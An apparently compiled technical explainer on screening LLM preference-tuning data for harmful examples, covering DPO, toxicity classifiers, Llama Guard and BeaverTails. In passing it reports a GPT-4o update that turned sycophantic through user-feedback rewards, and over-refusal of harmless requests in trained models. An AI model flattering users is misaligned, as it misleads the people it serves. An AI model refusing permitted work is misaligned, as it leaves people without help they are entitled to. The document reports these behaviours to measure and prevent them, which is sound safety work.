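# Filtering harmful examples out of preference-tuning data: toxicity classifiers, Llama Guard and BeaverTails

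## What preference tuning learns from, and where a filter can act

A language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers usually build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning usually follows, and trains the model on comparisons that each mark one answer to a request as better than another. These comparisons strongly influence how the finished model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Some comparisons mark a harmful answer as the better one, and training on them can undo some of the model's existing caution.

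Developers therefore screen preference data before training, using toxicity classifiers, guard models and probes. Toxicity classifiers score a text for insults, threats and similar language. Guard models such as Llama Guard check a prompt and its answer against a list of harm categories, and probes read a model's internal activations. Developers also collect safety datasets such as BeaverTails, in which they deliberately include harmful text. Whether removing an example makes a model safer depends largely on whether the harmful text is in the preferred or the rejected answer.

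### The preference pair and its judges

A preference pair consists of a prompt (x) and two answers to it, one marked chosen (y_w, for "win") and the other rejected (y_l, for "lose"). In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers choose the one they prefer. The label records only which answer they preferred, so one answer is marked chosen even when both are bad.

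Even experts can prefer an answer that is no safer than the alternative. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and also scored each answer on several safety criteria. The chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 39.0% to 46.0% of votes, depending on the criterion. Those figures include ties, so many of the pairs may not have differed in safety. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer scored no higher on any of the criteria.

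Other models now do much of the judging. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese and English models whose developers sampled four answers to each prompt and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. On most prompts, the judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 10. On one set of safety prompts, it scored safety from 1 to 5, and the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point. After this filter, safety pairs made up 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs used to train the smaller model, or less than 1%.

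Users of a deployed chatbot supply judgments too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) treats a heart reaction as a yes-or-no signal of preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, then used the predictions to select training data. What users like can differ from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in combination and notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

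### From a judgment to a training update

To learn from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects them to scores. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l, given x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

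The older method uses this rule in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, so that its scores predict the judges' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward, the best model under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Solving for the reward gives β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for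 each pair:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, which does not change.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. The LLM-jp-4 developers used 0.5.
- Each logarithm is therefore positive if the model has become more likely than the reference to give that answer, and negative if it has become less likely.

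The gradient shows what one pair does to the model. Write r̂(x, y) for β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the reward that the model implicitly assigns to an answer. Then:

∇L = −β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, largest when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are 0, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The formula has no term for what the answers say, and swapping the two labels reverses the direction of the push.

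The loss constrains only the gap between the two answers, so training on a pair reliably raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one but does not guarantee how the probability of either will change. With β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 8. The loss is exactly the same if they fall by 3 and by 13, even though the model has become less likely to give the chosen answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In *Suan*, which proposes an alternative loss, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) also measured a pronounced fall in the probability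 of chosen answers when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO.

### Four kinds of pair

Suppose a user writes: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" Safe answers might advise talking to the neighbour or wearing earplugs, while unsafe ones might advise making the dog ill or threatening the neighbour. A preference pair made from two of these answers falls into one of four classes, depending on whether each answer is safe and which one is preferred.

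| Chosen over rejected | Example | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe over safe | Talk to the neighbour, over earplugs | Favours the more useful of two acceptable answers |
| Safe over unsafe | Talk to the neighbour, over making the dog ill | Pushes the harmful answer down relative to a safe one |
| Unsafe over safe | Make the dog ill, over talking to the neighbour | Pushes the harmful answer up relative to a safe one |
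| Unsafe over unsafe | Make the dog ill, over threatening the neighbour | Favours one harmful answer over another |

Unsafe-over-safe pairs are the obvious target for a filter. Even a careful, well-meaning labeller can create them, because someone asked to pick the more helpful answer may well choose a detailed harmful one over a polite refusal. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found examples in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. After DPO on Dolci, the paper's models complied with harmful requests more often than they had after SFT.

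Safe-over-unsafe pairs contain the same sort of harmful text but have the opposite effect. Safety training normally uses such pairs. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the chosen answer as typically safe and the rejected one as typically unsafe. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own response. Refusals written by people inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills, apparently because the wording was so unlike its own. Refusals the model generated itself, under a suitable instruction, avoided both problems.

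A filter that deletes every pair containing harmful text removes these pairs along with the dangerous ones. In the example, the model would still learn that talking to the neighbour beats earplugs, but no remaining pair would make it less likely to advise making the dog ill. If the SFT model already tended to give that advice, preference tuning would not directly correct it. Training the model to imitate the safe answer, with the unsafe one discarded, is a weaker substitute. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small add-on that brings a model closer to a safer version of itself. Imitating the safer version's answers gave limited safety gains. DPO, with the original model's answers as the rejected ones, improved safety more but made the text worse. Combining the two methods gave answers that were both fluent and safe.

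The case for keeping unsafe-over-unsafe pairs is weaker. If the judge compared the two answers for harm, the pair records which is worse, but if the judge compared them for helpfulness, the winner is probably the more usable harmful advice. Either way, the update makes one harmful answer more likely relative to the other, and the pair contains no safe answer for the model to learn from.

Preference pairs in which both answers are safe can still make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. For over 70% of the prompts in the training data, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on a benchmark of unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also lowered the probability of similar refusals, and harmful answers had become more likely. Removing the pairs whose two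 answers were most similar in the model's internal representation prevented the drop. A filter that looks for harmful text would be unlikely to flag a pair of refusals.

### Where harm enters, and what a developer can do about it

Harm can enter a preference pair through the prompt, the chosen answer, the rejected answer or the judgment. A harmful prompt is seldom a fault. The DPO loss uses the probability of each answer given the prompt, not the probability of the prompt, so training does not push the model to produce the user's words. A model also needs some unsafe prompts to learn what to refuse. Harmful text in the chosen answer is usually a fault, but it is often included in the rejected answer deliberately, so that the model learns to avoid it.

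A bad preference judgment can do damage even when all the text is harmless. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish data that rewards refusing unsafe prompts, which may be a desirable safeguard, from data that rewards refusing benign requests for advice. The refusal could be worded identically in both cases, so judging whether a pair is good requires reading the prompt and answer together and knowing which answer was preferred.

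Once a filter has flagged a pair, a developer has several options:

- **Drop it.** This is the simplest response and needs no further information. The unit can be smaller than a pair, since some filters remove single words or passages.
- **Relabel it.** The developer judges the pair again by a different standard. *BSO* (2026) describes one method that subtracts a weighted harm score from the helpfulness score and relabels pairs by the result, which requires both a reward model and a cost model, a network that scores harm.
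- **Swap it.** If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one safe, exchanging the labels turns a harmful lesson into a useful one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) build *SafeDPO* around this step, which needs only a safe or unsafe label on each answer.
- **Reweight it.** The pair stays, with more or less influence, or with a different target for the gap between its answers.

Reweighting can express finer distinctions than keeping or deleting examples. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, set a target for the gap between the more helpful answer and the less helpful one. Before a small adjustment, their formula gives 1.5 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 1 if both are safe, 0 if neither is, and −0.5, which reverses the preference, if only the less helpful one is safe. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*,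 used BeaverTails pairs with separate judgments for helpfulness and harmlessness to train a series of models with different weights on the two.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that filtering can stop a model from learning something but cannot teach it anything that is missing from the data. Changing the reward directly can also strengthen a behaviour, and in their tests on refusals it gave more consistent results than filtering.

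### How to measure a filter

Most filters give each example a score and flag it if the score is above a **threshold**. A lower threshold catches more harmful examples but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

**Precision** is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. When precision is low, the developer discards a lot of good data or sends it for needless review.

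**Recall** is the share of harmful examples that the filter flags. Low recall leaves harmful examples in the training set. To estimate recall, someone has to check examples the filter passed as well as those it flagged.

The **base rate** is the share of harmful examples in the data before filtering, and it strongly affects precision. For example, a filter might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. If 20% of 100,000 answers are harmful, it flags 19,600, and 92% of those are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, it flags 2,880, and 31% of those are harmful.

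**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a filter's performance across all thresholds in one number between 0 and 1. A filter that guesses at random scores roughly the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore respectable when 2% of examples are harmful but no better than guessing when 40% are, which makes figures from different datasets hard to compare.

All of these depend on what counts as a harmful example. A filter could find harmful text with perfect precision and still delete every pair in the dataset that prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one, so researchers also test the trained model. The harmful-answer rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of unsafe test prompts that get an unsafe answer, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score of 0.

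**Over-refusal** is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a common test for it, has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. Reducing harmful answers can increase over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO gave some of the lowest harmful-answer rates among the methods they compared, but also more over-refusal.

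## How toxicity classifiers and guard models score an example

A filter usually gets the score it compares with its threshold from a toxicity classifier or a guard model. Toxicity classifiers came out of online comment moderation, while developers built guard models for chatbot conversations. The difference matters for preference data because a chatbot can give harmful advice in polite language, and the same sentence can be good advice after one prompt and dangerous after another.

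### Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation API

Perspective API is a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and for years it was the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack.

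Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe how Google built the model. They first trained it to restore missing passages in ordinary web text and in a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million records, most of them in English, which came from text that websites had sent to Perspective and which human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The finished network turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and computes each score from that list:

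score for attribute k = σ( w_k · h )

Here w_k is the weights learned for that attribute, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley-Terry model, so every score lies between 0 and 1. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so a comment can score high for both insult and threat.

Perspective is awkward for screening a chatbot's answers because it scores a short text in isolation, without the message it replies to. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, including 29 that used it to filter training data. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. A 300-word answer has around 1,800 characters, so its score would depend on little more than the first quarter. A developer can avoid this limit by scoring the answer in pieces and keeping the highest score.

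The chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the data. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half of the texts were toxic, far more than in most real data. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity on that set, or odds of 9 to 1. In data where 2% of texts are toxic, those odds are multiplied by 2/98, which gives about 0.18 to 1, or a chance of about 16%. A developer who deletes every text that scores 0.9 or higher therefore cannot assume that at least 90% of the deleted texts are toxic.

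Hartmann and colleagues also document that Perspective tends to give high scores to African-American English, posts by and about LGBTQ people, and reclaimed slurs. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter built on these scores removes harmless text from some communities and misses abuse in some languages.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with moving to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to check an earlier filter by rescoring its dataset. Even before the closure, the same text could get a different score later, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a popular test set with a later version, the number of prompts above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues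 have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for comparing later classifiers.

Detoxify, an open-source alternative from Unitary, avoids the versioning problem because developers can download it and keep their copy. But it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity because its training data come from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. According to Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the "original" model was trained on Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" model on Civil Comments, and the "multilingual" model on both, in seven languages. Up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. The models return scores for toxicity and, in most versions, for subtypes such as threat, obscenity and insult.

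Unitary cautions that Detoxify will probably classify a comment containing swear words as toxic, whatever the author's tone or intent. A friendly answer with a swear word can therefore score higher than courteous instructions for poisoning a dog. Unitary still distributes the models and also runs two of them as an online service, according to its *Detoxify endpoints*. The copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library, so a developer should record which copy produced a score.

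OpenAI's Moderation API covers more kinds of harmful chatbot output than Perspective and Detoxify. Its current model, omni-moderation, accepts text and images and has 13 categories, including "illicit", for advice on breaking the law, which the other two do not cover. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the training data as real-world text stripped of identifying details, examples labelled by experts, and synthetic examples. Some of the synthetic examples use sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence is a hateful example when the subject is a demographic group and a harmless one when the subject is an object such as a black blanket. OpenAI added these pairs because earlier versions reacted to the mere mention of certain groups.

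For each text, OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 should correspond to roughly an 80% chance that the text belongs in the category. The service is free and still running, although OpenAI shut down the older text-only models in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). In its developer guide, OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that rules based on the scores may need recalibrating. The same filter may therefore delete a different share of a dataset after an upgrade.

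### Turning scores into a filter

A classifier with 13 categories returns 13 scores, which must be reduced to one decision to keep or remove the example. A common method is to compare the highest score with a threshold. If an answer's highest scores are 0.62 for illicit advice, 0.35 for violence and 0.08 for harassment, the filter uses 0.62. It would flag the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and pass it at 0.7.

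*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) counts a text as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5, while other research uses 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose a threshold for one study without reporting it. A threshold that worked on newspaper comments may not suit a chatbot's answers, so it is safer to label a few hundred examples from the data being filtered and check how many harmful ones fall on each side of the threshold.

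A developer can set a separate threshold for each category, such as a low one for sexual content involving minors and a high one for violence, which is common in harmless fiction. Using only the highest score across categories treats a 0.6 for violence and a 0.6 for child abuse as equally good reasons to delete an example.

A toxicity classifier trained on comments learns to recognise hostile language, but much harmful advice contains none, and changing the threshold can't fix this. Inan and colleagues at Meta tested Perspective on answers about guns and illegal weapons and obtained an AUPRC of 0.048, close to random guessing. In response, they built a different kind of classifier.

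### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that existing moderation tools did not distinguish between a user who asks for something and an assistant that provides it. The tools also enforced a fixed policy, which developers could not change. Llama Guard is a version of the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that Meta fine-tuned to write safety verdicts. Each request to it contains four parts:

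1. An instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. A numbered list of harm categories, with guidelines on what a message may and may not do in each.
3. The conversation, which can have one exchange or many.
4. The required format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the violated categories on the second.

Llama Guard's original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers crimes that don't fit elsewhere. Many borderline cases depend on the guidelines. For example, when a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, the self-harm guideline makes any reply without links to suitable health resources unsafe, even if it is sensible and entirely supportive. Developers who disagree with that rule should change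 it before filtering.

The paper illustrates the difference between the two checks with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's message "safe" and the assistant's "unsafe", adding the category number for criminal planning. The same model does both checks, and only the instruction changes. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds that the prompt must not include the assistant's answer when Llama Guard checks the user's message.

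A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is too coarse for choosing a threshold, but Llama Guard also provides a score. Language models write in small units called tokens, and before each token they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score:

s = P( first token is "unsafe", given the instruction, categories and conversation )

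If nearly all the probability falls on these two tokens, s is close to σ( z_unsafe − z_safe ), where each z is the raw number the model computes for a token before converting it to a probability. When the model writes its most likely token, the threshold is effectively 0.5, but a developer who reads the probability can choose a different one. Listing a single category in the request gives a score for that category alone.

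To build Llama Guard's training data, Inan and colleagues started with conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from an Anthropic model. They kept only the first message of each conversation and had one of Meta's own models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, specialists in provoking unsafe behaviour, then labelled the prompt and the answer separately and gave each a category. Three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompt-answer pairs were used for training.

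The fine-tuning data are all in English and cover some categories thinly. The red team put 3,915 prompts under criminal planning but only 166 under guns and illegal weapons and 89 under self-harm. The share of unsafe answers is also unusually high, at 53%. In a preference dataset with far fewer harmful answers, the scores may overstate the risk for the same reason as Perspective's, so a developer should again check the threshold against labelled examples.

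Inan and colleagues altered some training examples so that Llama Guard would follow the categories in the request instead of memorising its own. In some, they removed random categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. Developers can therefore adapt the model by rewriting the list, either with new category descriptions alone or with two to four examples per category added. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled by its own rules, AUPRC rose from 0.837 with the original categories to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 with examples added. The gains are modest, perhaps because the two sets of rules overlap a good deal.

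### What later versions changed

Meta has since replaced the six categories with a longer list from MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains shared AI benchmarks. The hosting company Featherless describes Llama Guard 2, the first version to use the list, in *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024). Llama Guard 3 came in several sizes, including a small model described in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B*, and also had a version for images. The newest version is Llama Guard 4.

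| Version | Size and starting model | Categories | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 | 6 | Separate checks for prompts and answers |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion, Llama 3 | 11 | Categories from MLCommons |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion, Llama 3.1 | 14 | Eight languages; use of search and code tools |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion, Llama 3.2 | 13 | Much smaller |
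| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion, Llama 4 Scout | 14 | Text and several images in one model |

The scoring method stayed the same through these changes. In *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta still recommends applying a threshold to the probability of the first token. The source of the labels changed in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, where people labelled some of the training examples and the much larger model Llama 3.1 405B labelled the rest.

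*Llama Guard 4 12B* describes how Meta built the newest version of Llama Guard from Llama 4 Scout, which has layers with one shared block and sixteen specialist blocks. Meta removed the specialist blocks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the data from previous versions, plus new examples with several images and in several languages. About three quarters of the training data is text only. The model fits on a single GPU, which matters to a developer with hundreds of thousands of answers to score.

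The longer list changes which examples a filter removes. Llama Guard 4 classes advice on making the neighbour's dog ill under violent crimes, which explicitly include animal abuse, and advice on threatening the neighbour under non-violent crimes. Both would probably have been unsafe under the 2023 rules too. But it also has categories for defamation, privacy, intellectual property, false information about elections, and specialised medical, legal or financial advice. A developer who upgrades from the original version and keeps the default list could start deleting ordinary medical answers from a dataset.

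Some of these categories are also hard to judge from text alone. Whether a statement about a person is defamatory depends on whether it is true. Meta warns that the defamation, intellectual property and election categories may require up-to-date facts that the model lacks. Examples flagged in these categories are better sent to a human reviewer than deleted.

### Detecting refusals and reading a policy

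Llama Guard's verdict doesn't show whether a response is a refusal, which often matters in preference data. A refusal to explain how to kill a computer process is safe by almost any list of harms, yet a pair that marks it as chosen can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. WildGuard, another guard model, classifies refusals as well as harm. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model trained for several such tasks at once on its own large dataset, WildGuardTrain.

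A refusal label and a label for the prompt together let a developer pick out refusals of harmless requests and leave the wanted refusals alone. A harmful prompt can also get a safe answer that isn't a refusal, such as advice on a lawful way to deal with the problem. A safe-or-unsafe label on the answer alone doesn't distinguish these three cases. A developer who uses Llama Guard can approximate the missing refusal label by asking a general language model whether each answer refuses.

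Training fixes WildGuard's definition of harm. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants its chatbot to offer general wellness advice but never a diagnosis. A guard model trained to flag all medical advice would reject the permitted answers, and changing its behaviour would require collecting data and retraining it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer instead supplies a written policy along with the text to check, and can edit the policy without changing the model. The developer can therefore filter the training data by the same rules that the finished chatbot is supposed to follow.

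*CourtGuard* presents a more elaborate system for checking answers against a written policy, which works with any capable language model. The system first finds the passages of the policy that are most relevant to an answer. One copy of the model then argues that the answer breaks the rules, and another argues that it does not, over two rounds by default. A third copy, acting as judge, gives the answer 1 to 3 points for breaking the policy and 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. Developers can send the borderline answers to human reviewers, and the cited passages show reviewers why the system flagged an answer. The system needs at least five model responses for each answer, while Llama Guard needs one token.

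Suleymanov and colleagues class both Llama Guard and WildGuard as static models. That seems too strict for Llama Guard, because developers can rewrite its categories in the request, even if its training centred on one list and the measured benefit of rewriting was small. The difference between Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard is one of degree. A developer with ordinary harm categories may get by with Llama Guard, while one with unusual rules has more reason to use a model built to apply them.

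A written policy also makes whoever writes it responsible for defining harm. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers track changes to these prompts no more carefully than companies tracked changes to their models. Two teams using the same guard model with slightly different policy wording can delete different examples, so the dataset's records should include the wording.

### One refusal, several verdicts

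Suppose a preference dataset contains the prompt "How can I make my neighbour's dog ill without getting caught?" The chosen answer is: "I can't help with that. Poisoning a dog is cruel and illegal. You could keep a log of the barking and report it to the council." The rejected answer explains what to put in the dog's food. Preferring the refusal is the right lesson, and whether the pair survives depends on what the filter reads. These are the verdicts that Llama Guard 4's definitions imply for the chosen answer, leaving aside any mistakes by the model:

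| What the filter scores | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Unsafe | The user wants help with hurting an animal |
| The prompt and the answer separately, flagging the example if either is unsafe | Unsafe | The prompt is enough to trigger the flag |
| The answer together with its prompt | Safe | The answer declines and suggests a lawful remedy |

A toxicity classifier that scored only the answer might well also rate it safe, but it might instead flag the words about poisoning. OpenAI warns that its Moderation API can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. The score would then depend on whether the refusal names what it refuses to do, which is a poor reason to delete it.

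A more basic problem with scoring only the prompt is that both answers in a preference pair share it, so they get the same score. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels doesn't change that score, so it doesn't indicate whether the pair trains the model to give the harmful answer or to refuse. A filter based on it would delete every pair about poisoning dogs, including those that train the model to refuse.

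Meta describes a similar trade-off in deployed chatbots. Checking the user's message catches unsafe requests early, but checking the answer instead lets the chatbot respond safely to them. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking the user's message reduced unsafe answers more but also led to more refusals.

Scoring the answer alone also fails in the opposite direction. The answer "Mix it into some wet food and he won't notice" is helpful after a question about giving a dog its tablets, but it is an instruction for animal abuse after the question about making a neighbour's dog ill. A classifier that reads only the answer gives it the same score both times, so it misclassifies one of the two cases at any threshold.

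Llama Guard can avoid this error if it receives the prompt too. When instructed to check the assistant's message, it classifies the answer in the context of the question, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Each label in BeaverTails also applies to a question and its answer as one unit.

### Scoring a preference pair

A preference pair needs two scores, because its effect depends on which answer is harmful. With a guard model of the Llama Guard type, the procedure is as follows:

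1. Choose a model version and a list of categories, and save the exact wording of the list.
2. Join the prompt to the chosen answer, ask the guard model to check the assistant's message, and record the probability of "unsafe". Call this s_w.
3. Do the same for the prompt and the rejected answer, in a separate request, so that neither answer affects the other's score. Call this s_l.
4. Store both scores with the pair, along with any categories that the model lists.
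5. Choose a threshold, and use it to sort the pair into one of the four classes.

If the prompt ends a longer conversation, both requests should include the earlier messages, since they can change what an answer means. The table shows invented scores with a threshold of 0.5.

| Chosen, s_w | Rejected, s_l | Class | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | Safe over safe | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.96 | Safe over unsafe | 0.96 |
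| 0.96 | 0.03 | Unsafe over safe | 0.96 |
| 0.94 | 0.97 | Unsafe over unsafe | 0.97 |

A developer who stored only the higher score, or only the average, could not tell the second row, a useful safety lesson, from the third, which teaches the opposite. Keeping the raw scores instead of the verdicts also lets the developer change the threshold later without running the guard model again.

Llama Guard can score a full preference dataset with a manageable amount of compute. The 154,561 pairs used for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would require 309,122 requests, each producing a single token if the developer does not need the categories. A *CourtGuard* debate over every answer would require about 1.5 million longer responses. A developer could reasonably run Llama Guard on every answer and reserve the debate for those with scores near the threshold.

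Scoring both answers in a pair also gives the guard model two chances to make a mistake. If it misjudges 5% of answers, and its mistakes on the two answers are independent, it will misclassify about 10% of pairs. If the developer drops every pair with an unsafe chosen answer, mistakes about the rejected answer have no effect, so only s_w needs a carefully chosen threshold. Swapping the labels is riskier, because if the guard model has missed harm in the rejected answer, that answer becomes the chosen one and the model being trained still learns something harmful from the pair. It therefore makes sense to require a very low s_l as well as a high s_w before swapping.

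The guard model that filtered the data is a poor choice for testing the finished chatbot. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the models trained on it, which hid the classifier's errors in both steps. If Llama Guard misses certain kinds of harmful answers during filtering, it will probably miss them when the chatbot produces them. A different guard model or a human review of sampled answers is more likely to catch them.

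## How BeaverTails was labelled, and what its labels mean

A guard model that judges an answer in light of its prompt must be trained on examples whose labels cover the two together. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built a widely used dataset of such examples, and they explain in *BeaverTails* how their annotators decided what was safe. A developer who trains or tests a filter on the data adopts those decisions, some of which are unusual.

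### From red-team questions to labelled answers

Ji and colleagues drew their prompts from two existing collections, one of which was Anthropic's record of conversations in which people tried to get a chatbot to give harmful answers. They kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context to questions that were too short or incomplete. The average prompt has about 14 words.

Alpaca-7B, an early Llama model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote several answers to each prompt, averaging 61 words each. Ji and colleagues set the temperature to 1.5 to make the answers varied. A model divides its raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. If one token's score is 3 higher than another's, it is about 20 times as likely at a temperature of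 1, but only about 7 times as likely at 1.5.

About 70 annotators then worked in two stages. In the first, they checked each question and answer against 14 harm categories:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
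- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A question-answer pair was labelled "safe" only if none of the 14 harm categories applied. In the second stage, annotators saw a prompt with several answers and their safety labels, and ranked the answers once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

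Ji and colleagues adopted the two stages after a single combined task failed. Annotators and researchers disagreed so often about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question that much of the early ranking data was unusable. The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Splitting the safety judgment into 14 smaller questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These figures measure how well the annotators learned the researchers' standard, not whether other people would share it.

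The dataset has two releases. The smaller one contains 30,207 question-answer pairs, each labelled by one annotator. The larger one has 333,963 labelled rows, but these are repeated annotations of only 99,734 unique pairs, about 3.34 for each. Counting rows would overestimate the variety of the data more than threefold. Splitting the rows at random would also put many of the same answers in both the training and test sets, so it is safer to keep all the rows for one prompt in the same set.

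In the larger release, 44.64% of the labels are safe and 55.36% are unsafe. The unsafe share is probably much higher than in an ordinary preference dataset.

### What "risk-neutral" means

Ji and colleagues call a question-answer pair risk-neutral when the pair as a whole neither promotes harm nor creates a risk in any category. A pair with a harmful question can therefore be safe if the answer removes the danger, as the refusal to help poison the neighbour's dog does.

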